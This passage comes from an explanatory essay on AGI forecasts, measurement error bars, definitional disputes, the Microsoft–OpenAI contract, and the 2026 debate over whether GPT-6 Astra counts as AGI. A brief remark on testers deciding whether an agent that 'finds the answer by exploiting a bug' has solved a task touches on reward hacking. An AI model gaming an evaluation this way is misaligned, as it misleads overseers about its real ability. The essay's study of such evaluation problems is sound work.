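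Error bars can also shrink as failures become rarer, as long as the number of trials grows faster than the failure rate falls. If a fleet cuts its crash rate to a tenth while driving 100 times as far, it has ten times as many crashes to count, and the error bar narrows to about a third of its former width relative to the crash rate. A driverless taxi company earns money while collecting this data, because every trip is also a trial. Testers of AI agents have to pay for each new long task and for the people who do it first. Crashes are also usually easy to identify, whereas METR had to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol had really solved its tasks.

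Crash records can't confirm Karpathy's claim about effort, because they count failures, not the engineering behind each improvement. They also cover only the places and conditions where a company chooses to run its cars. A million safe miles in a sunny city are weak evidence about how safely the cars would drive in snow, even if the error bar is narrow.

### Would longer tasks solve the problem?

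METR's data support half of what this view predicts. AI can complete much longer software tasks than it could in 2023. But uncertainty about how long a task the most capable models can complete has grown since 2025, because the tests now have too few tasks that those models fail.

Someone who holds the view can reply that this is a fault in the tests rather than evidence about AI. A bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms can't weigh a heavier person, but that doesn't make the person's weight uncertain. If the tests are at fault, adding longer tasks should shrink the error bars, and there is good evidence that it does. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The error bar for Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes, a ratio of 11.5, to 170–729 minutes, a ratio of 4.3.

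The expanded suite helped only briefly, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it "nearly saturated". If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, raising the longest tasks from 30 hours to 240 would extend the suite's useful life by about 13 months. Timing ten people on a single 240-hour task would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than one person does in a year. Longer tasks also would not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, because testers would still have to decide whether an agent that finds the answer by exploiting a bug has completed the task.

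## What the spread in forecasts of AGI's date measures

Better tests would show what current models can do, but not when a later model will qualify as AGI. For that, people rely on timeline forecasts, and those circulating in 2026 have medians ranging from 2027 to 2116. The forecasters disagree about the future of AI, but they are also answering different questions, and a survey's wording can shift the answers by decades.

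### Different questions, different dates

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, has two long-running questions about AGI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) asks about a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
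- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), sets a harder Turing test, in which judges spend two hours trying to identify the machine and can send it images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, average 90% on exam questions from many subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

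*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds this second definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do most remote jobs and still fail on the model car. But nothing on the list requires long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system might pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

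AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about two milestones: high-level machine intelligence, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour, when machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones rather than a single threshold. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

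| Milestone | Forecast made | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures: Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus: first general AI | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts: high-level machine intelligence | 2023 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
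| AI Impacts: full automation of labour | 2023 | 2116 |

The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. For one person who held both views, the chance of agreement by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

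The definitions of the two AI Impacts milestones don't easily explain the 69-year gap between them. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment, which they say full automation requires. But the survey told researchers to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should then come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the surveyed researchers placed it in the next century. They seem to have pictured something more demanding when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

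The wording of a survey question affects forecasts even when the definition of AGI stays the same. Researchers can ask for the year in which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, or for the chance that it arrives by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years.

### Disagreement about the world and about the word

The law of total variance shows how much of a spread comes from definitions. If T is the forecast date and D is the definition,

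Var(T) = E[Var(T | D)] + Var(E[T | D])

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. The first term on the right is the average variance among forecasts that share a definition. The second is the variance of the average dates across definitions.

Suppose forecasts that share a definition have a standard deviation of 15 years, while the average dates for different definitions have a standard deviation of 3 years. The total variance is 225 + 9 = 234, so definitions account for 9/234, or 4%. Now suppose more evidence reduces the standard deviation within each definition to 2 years. If the definitions don't change and their average dates stay as far apart, definitions account for 9/13 of the variance, or 69%, and most of the disagreement about the date is then about what "AGI" means.

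In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared approaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can put off choosing between San Francisco and San Jose, because the 50 miles between them are less than 2% of the trip, but a driver 100 miles away has to choose soon. The comparison assumes that the driver knows the remaining distance, while forecasters don't know how far away AGI is.

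In August 2025, differences in definition accounted for only a small part of the spread in Metaculus forecasts. The middle half of the forecast, from the 25% date to the 75% date, covered about 4 years for weakly general AI and 14 years for the first general AI. If we treat each forecast as a bell curve and weight the two questions equally, the 5-year gap between their medians accounts for about 10% of the total variance.

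Other pairs of definitions give very different shares. Two medians 69 years apart, like those from AI Impacts, have a standard deviation of 34.5 years between them. That gap would account for at least half the variance unless the forecasts for each milestone had a standard deviation of more than 34.5 years. The share depends on which definitions someone includes, and adding one very demanding definition can make any debate look mainly about words.

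A stricter definition can also come with an earlier date. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied a chance of about 20% by 2039 for an easier standard of ability. The experts' definition adds conditions on price and commercial release, but those could hardly explain a difference of more than a decade. Some of the gap may come from news in the roughly six months between the two forecasts, and the rest is disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

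The same survey shows how much people can disagree about a quantity with an exact definition. Respondents forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

People who choose to forecast AGI may also differ from those who don't. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the Metaculus definition of AGI gave a median estimate of only a 25% chance by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT's release, so their lower figure partly reflects older evidence.

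### Why a rising forecast first becomes less certain

A forecast of whether AGI will exist by a given date has a yes-or-no outcome. If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability of yes.

| Probability of AGI by the date | Variance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.09 |

Someone whose probability of AGI by 2030 rises from 10% to 50% becomes less certain of the outcome, and doesn't become as certain as before until the probability reaches 90%. People say they are "more confident" of AGI by 2030 whenever their probability goes up, even though a rise toward 50% makes them less certain whether it will arrive by then.

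The forecast of a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 is alarming, but its variance is between 0.23 and 0.25, which is at or near the maximum. A sceptic who gave the same event a 2% chance would be claiming to know far more, since the variance of that forecast is about 0.02.

The arrival of AGI by a given date is a single event that can't be repeated, unlike a system's attempts at a task. Uncertainty about the outcome therefore falls only when the forecast probability moves towards 0% or 100%.

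### Whether forecasts must narrow as AGI approaches

A forecast of AGI's date has a spread in years, which depends on how the chance of AGI changes from year to year. Suppose the chance is 10% in every year that AGI has not yet arrived. The forecast for the remaining wait then stays the same, including its spread, however many years pass without AGI. Suppose instead that the chance is 2% in the first year and rises by 2 percentage points each year. The table gives the number of years until the total chance of AGI reaches each level.

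| Yearly chance | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10%, seen from the start | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Always 10%, after ten years without AGI | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| Rising, seen from the start | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Rising, after ten years without AGI | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If the chance of AGI arriving rises each year, the middle half of the forecast shrinks from six years to three. So anyone who expects forecasts to narrow is assuming that something raises that chance from year to year, such as more computing power or better AI researchers.

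In practice nobody knows the yearly chance of AGI arriving, and each year without it is some evidence that the chance is low. Tom Davidson took account of this in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He then asked what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that it had not produced AGI by the end of 2020.

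Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession. If all n trials so far have failed, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the chance for the following year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%. But the rule also implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year, which is absurd.

He therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability based on how often comparable technologies had succeeded. In his preferred version, if that probability is 1/X, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(X + n). His central choice was 1/300, which gives a chance of 1/364 on the next trial after 64 failures, and a total chance of about 4% by 2036. He called the results semi-informative priors because they use a little historical information but ignore how close current systems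 look to AGI.

Under this rule, forecasts widen over time. In 2020 the median remaining wait was 363 years, and each year without AGI would add another year. But the result changes if a trial is a given percentage increase in research effort or computing power instead of a calendar year. AI companies have been increasing both quickly, so each year contains more trials and the yearly chance of AGI can rise. With the central first-trial probability, defining trials by research effort gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and defining them by computing power gave 15%.

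Davidson combined the three methods, reserved some weight for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He meant the 8% as a starting point. To go from there to 50%, someone would need evidence about 12 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Forecasters disagree partly about whether the progress since 2020 is evidence that strong. Under Davidson's method, the failure of decades of research to produce AGI isn't enough to conclude that it is unlikely soon. He found that a figure below about 5% required believing, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

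### Whether published forecasts have narrowed

The Metaculus forecast for the first general AI became wider during 2025. The first row comes from the Metaculus question page in February.

| Forecast made | 25% | 50% | 75% | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 11.5 years |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 | 14 years |
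| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | 16.7 years |

The forecast narrowed slightly relative to the length of the wait. In February the 75% date was about eight times as far away as the 25% date, and by October it was a little under seven times as far. This happened because the early dates moved further into the future, which is not what people usually mean when they say that AGI is coming into focus.

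The middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI spanned 4.4 years in July 2025 and still did at the end of August. Over the next eleven months, its median moved from April 2027 to August 2028, even as AI improved rapidly. One possible reason is that the question depends on particular tests. The Loebner Prize no longer takes place, so forecasters have to guess when somebody will stage a similar contest and try the other three tasks on the same system. The forecast date therefore depends partly on testers' interest as well as on AI's ability.

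A combined forecast may also change because different people are forecasting, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out. The number of Metaculus users forecasting the date of the first general AI rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 in August. If the newcomers were more sceptical than the original group, the median could have moved later without anyone changing their mind. The essay therefore follows individual forecasters, and it found that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI Futures moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

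When AI Futures revised its model at the end of December 2025, Kokotajlo said that his prediction was now "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April 2026 his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of Kokotajlo's change came from his assumption about the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, which he cut from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

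Even a carefully worded milestone leaves doubt about which measurement corresponds to it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in August that they weren't sure any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They had added other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers, and felt "somewhat more confident" in dates that had barely changed.

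Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Everyone who wrote the November update now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median had been about 2030. Zvi himself puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

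Lifland and colleagues' new estimates agree quite closely, with their methods putting the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. But several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would shift many of the dates together. METR was also much less sure of the speed-up than the close agreement between methods suggests. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

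Narrow forecasts are useful only if they are right. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared earlier predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted in spring 2026 that METR's best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

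These results concern near-term abilities, and nobody can score a forecast of AGI until it arrives or the forecast date passes. People who underestimated progress over the last 18 months may still be right that the remaining steps are hard. But their errors suggest that many forecasters' ranges were too narrow at the early end.

### What a range around one probability means

Forecasters sometimes put a range around a single probability, as Davidson did with his 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036. His range shows how much the probability depends on his assumptions. It differs from the error bar on a success rate because there is no underlying rate of AGI arriving by 2036 that more trials would reveal.

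A range can also reflect disagreement between people. The 35–65% range from AI Futures appears to cover its authors' different estimates. If one author says 35% and another says 65%, each may be fairly sure of that estimate, and more data would bring the estimates closer only if the two agreed on how to interpret it.

The range may instead describe how much a forecaster expects their estimate to change. Suppose Carla gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2032 and is waiting for a report on the latest models. She thinks the report is equally likely to lower her estimate to 20% or raise it to 80%. David also says 50%, but he doesn't expect to learn anything useful before 2032. Carla has a good reason to postpone a decision until she has read the report, but David gains nothing by waiting.

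The law of total variance applies to Carla's forecast too. Her variance today is 0.25. After the report it will be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 whether she moves up or down, and the variance of the move is 0.3² = 0.09. The report should therefore remove 0.09 / 0.25 = 36% of her uncertainty about the outcome.

Carla's two possible forecasts average 50%, the same as her current one. If she expected the report to raise her forecast on average, she should raise it now. Zvi criticizes the reaction to METR's findings on similar grounds. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had already said enough about their internal pace that people should have shortened their timelines months earlier. One could reply that a company's claims about itself are weaker evidence than an outside examination, so people who waited for METR were not necessarily mistaken.

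### A share of votes reported as a chance

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. But instead of asking for that chance, the survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as "best matching" the state of AI at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the question.

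A panelist has to choose the "best matching" of the three scenarios, even if none fits well. A world somewhat short of the rapid scenario might still resemble it more than the other two, so a vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that AI had done everything in the description.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes another problem: a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives a majority for that scenario no chance. Another expert might think there is a 46% chance that just over half the panel will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. That expert also expects a share of about 23%, so the survey answer alone can't distinguish the two.

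The original report put a 95% confidence interval of 22.1% to 23.7% around the experts' average. The interval showed only how precisely the survey had measured their average answer to a question about other people's votes. Its narrowness does not mean that experts were sure of the chance of rapid progress.

The institute quickly accepted the point about "best matching" and promised to correct its report. It later reworded the results as predicted shares of the panel, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), its announcement of the survey. The critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario described very rapid progress and might have drawn people's answers upwards. A researcher at the institute replied that it had not designed the question to cover extreme possibilities, and that other questions in the survey did.

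In its 2026 question about AGI, the institute does ask for the probability that more than half the panel will agree AGI exists, but this is still a question about the panel's opinion. If experts took ten years to accept that a system from 2040 had met the definition, a forecaster who foresaw both the system and the delay would correctly answer 2050.

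## Who decides that a line has been crossed, and on what evidence

Companies whose contract depends on whether AGI exists can't wait for experts to agree, as forecasters can. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, had such a contract until April 2026, and they tried several ways of deciding whether OpenAI had built AGI.

### The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI

Under the original terms, Microsoft's licence covered only what OpenAI built before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Declaring AGI would have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable systems, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to object.

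The contract also reportedly defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits, according to a summary of a March 2026 article by the journalist Jeremy Kahn. Accountants can check profits, but profits depend on prices, competitors and the cost of computing as well as on what a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, or build a system that can do every kind of mental work and give it away. Judging whether a system is "capable" of generating the profits is harder, because somebody has to predict them before the company earns them.

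In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Less now depended on the panel's decision, since Microsoft's licence for models and products would last until 2032 either way. But OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods then or in 2030, whichever came first. A panel reduces the conflict of interest, but neither company can predict its decision unless it has a written standard.

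The April 2026 amendment made the panel's verdict irrelevant by setting fixed end dates. As the technology newsletter Stratechery reported, Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, though no longer an exclusive one. OpenAI will keep paying a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

This is awkward for people who want a fixed line to settle disputes. Hendrycks and colleagues published a detailed test in October 2025, and the two companies didn't adopt it. With billions of dollars at stake, they would have had reason to fight over every weight and pass mark in it. Drawing a line may still be possible, but the episode suggests that a line in a contract has to be easy to check and hard for either side to influence, and a date meets those conditions better than any existing test of AGI.

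The April amendment also meant that a declaration of AGI by OpenAI, which could previously have started a dispute with Microsoft, no longer had any effect on the contract. Siegler concludes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI has become a marketing term, and he sees no downside for OpenAI in using it as one.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Brockman ended a press briefing before the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era." Earlier in the briefing, he had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

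He was more cautious in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next model would cross most people's threshold. This is a much weaker claim than saying Astra is AGI, because it would still be true if only the next model qualified.

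Three days after Astra's launch, Nvidia's Jensen Huang dropped his earlier qualification and wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had sold it the chips that trained Astra. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. He did not define AGI, though in the spring he had used a modest definition about a billion-dollar app. OpenAI's official account had announced Astra with a list of test results and had not used the term.

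Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Fortune (2026), he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, which Huang plainly did. That doesn't make Huang's claim false, but if he would have said the same about any impressive model trained on Nvidia's chips, his statement is weak evidence about Astra. Marcus also has interests, including his reputation as a critic and a bet that he wins if AI falls short.

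The bet with Miles Brundage at least gives him a published standard, which requires AI to succeed at eight of ten tasks. The forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him as writing, when Astra came out, that no AI had yet succeeded at any of them as far as he knew. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that by 6 September he thought Astra might manage one or two. Both statements are estimates, because no judges had examined Astra's work on the tasks.

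The research and advisory firm Forrester also had a written standard but reached the opposite verdict. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judges that Astra meets the first of four stages. It credits Astra with writing its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games, but notes that what Astra learns disappears when the run ends.

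Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria 13 months before Astra. But its first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision", which drops both the breadth and the independence that most people expect of AGI. Forrester also complains that Marcus helped to write the ten-ability definition and then argued from the ten tasks of his bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. The complaint about consistency is fair, though both standards were public long before Astra.

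### One model, two scores

The most often cited evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so these figures aren't the share of games that Astra solved. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

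ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six settings of how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. The two headline scores also come from different settings. The harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort.

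The harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from a model's earlier work. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer built.

OpenAI had already measured the effect on an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, without changing the model itself, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

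Both of Astra's scores are therefore valid, but one measures Astra with a notebook and the other measures Astra with a working memory. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer intended. Repeating the tests in either harness wouldn't eliminate the difference between the two scores.

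ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. That is demanding, because the harness wipes a model's thoughts after each move, while human testers kept theirs. The adapter therefore looks fairer for comparing AI with people, but measuring progress between models requires scores from the same harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in its own coverage, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

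ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI even with a nearly perfect score. It had said at the launch of the test that such a score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it noted that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC-AGI-3 can thus provide evidence that a system isn't AGI, but even a high score can't establish that it is. ARC Prize announced this limit when the best system was scoring 0.5%, which weakens any complaint that no result would have satisfied it.

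### Tests that nobody had run

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a scholarly association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) starts from the fact that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

OpenAI's own results for Astra varied widely. It scored 97.6% on the research mathematics of FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles office work. Before Astra's release, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had anticipated this pattern in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objecting that people confuse high test scores with flexibility in the real world.

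Astra had no results on some famous tests. The Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. No one had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The Society's list of proposals also includes Nilsson's employment test and tests of robots, which a language model can't take without additional equipment.

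The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI had announced a possible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. A company could own several systems that together do everything AGI requires without any one of them being AGI.

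Later assessments did not settle the matter. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an analysis from China, argues that the disagreement itself shows that AGI has not arrived, because a real crossing would have ended the debate. That follows only if everyone uses the same standard. People with different standards will keep disagreeing while some of those standards have been met and others have not. Brockman's interviewer remarked that AI had obviously learned to talk like a human long ago, yet nobody agrees on the day that happened.

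Musser concluded two weeks after the launch that people would draw a precise line only because "they have decided enough is enough". In November the same argument arose over the word "superintelligence". A mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had used Claude to complete a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still couldn't drive a car everywhere, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reported. AI's abilities are uneven, and Musk was judging it by its best performance while LeCun was judging it by one of its worst. At the end of that month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind, still described AGI as an ambition, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves,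 says DeepMind chief*.

### How the five views read the evidence

People who want a fixed line would say that Huang's claim can't be true or false until he names one. Astra probably falls far short of the Marcus and Brundage test but has passed Forrester's. They can accept both verdicts because the two written tests ask different questions, and they would want someone to grade Astra on the ten abilities before anyone argued further.

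If AGI is a matter of degree, Brockman's "era" is a better description than Huang's "arrived", and a set of scores ranging from 41% to 98% describes Astra better than either word. This would also explain why Brockman could not choose between three successive models, if each is only somewhat better than the one before.

Astra's scores suggest rapid and steady improvement more than a break, although supporters of a real jump can quote ARC Prize, which called Astra a "noticeable step-function change". In the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The second rise is much bigger in percentage points, but the two are almost equal in log-odds, because each multiplied the odds by about 20. This calculation is only rough because the score depends on efficiency. Astra's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was also only slightly above the earlier trend.

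There may be a real jump on a smaller scale. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

September went much as Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AGI is a milestone, would have predicted. The president of the company that built the model could not name the moment, and its main partner had already replaced AGI with dates. Siegler wrote that nothing would change overnight. Huxiu describes an AI that ran a San Francisco shop on its own and, through poor judgement, left rent unpaid and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop is weak evidence about AI in general, but it shows how a capable system can fail at a job that no exam covers.

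Of the five views, the one that combines high success with narrow error bars gives the clearest answer, which is no. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. If a system's average success rate over a set of tasks is m, it can reach 80% on at most m/0.8 of them, since a larger share would push the average above m. Astra's limit is therefore 0.414/0.8, or about 52% of tasks, on AutomationBench and about 74% on Agents' Last Exam. Assuming that these scores count complete successes, Astra could not meet a required breadth of 90% on either test, however narrow its error bars were. It could meet that requirement only on a task distribution that gave most of the weight to tasks like mathematics and puzzles.

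### Acting before a danger is proven

In the same weeks, OpenAI formally decided that one of its models had crossed another line. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous abilities, sets a "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as its first Critical model. When the release began two days later, OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

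The stricter controls therefore came more than three weeks before the designation. Anthropic had taken a similar approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Neither company waited for proof that a model could carry out a serious attack, because the attack may already have happened by the time there is proof.

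Announcing AGI requires the opposite approach. If OpenAI had said in August that it could not rule out that Astra was AGI, hardly anyone would have accepted this as an achievement.

### Which end of the error bar to use

Both attitudes fit a single rule. Under it, people take precautions against a danger when the top of the error bar reaches or passes the line, and accept a claim of achievement when the bottom does. The view based on error bars already uses this second, lower-bound test.

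| Error bar | If the line marks a danger | If the line marks an achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below the line | no extra safeguards | reject the claim |
| Includes the line | apply safeguards | wait for more evidence |
| Entirely above the line | apply safeguards | accept the claim |

Suppose a company decides to apply its strictest safeguards to any model that would succeed in at least 40% of simulated attacks. One model succeeds in 12 of 40, or 30%, with an error bar from about 18% to 45%. The company should apply the safeguards because the true rate could be above 40%, but it could not honestly advertise a 40% success rate to customers who test their own defences. If it then runs 400 attacks and 120 succeed, the error bar shrinks to between 26% and 35%, and the company can relax the safeguards.

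In both cases missing evidence counts against the developer, which is sensible because the developer has the model and gains from releasing or praising it. If companies used the lower bound for dangers, they could avoid safeguards by testing very little. A model that succeeded in two out of two attacks would have a lower bound of only 34%, so it would not be subject to the strictest safeguards despite never having failed.

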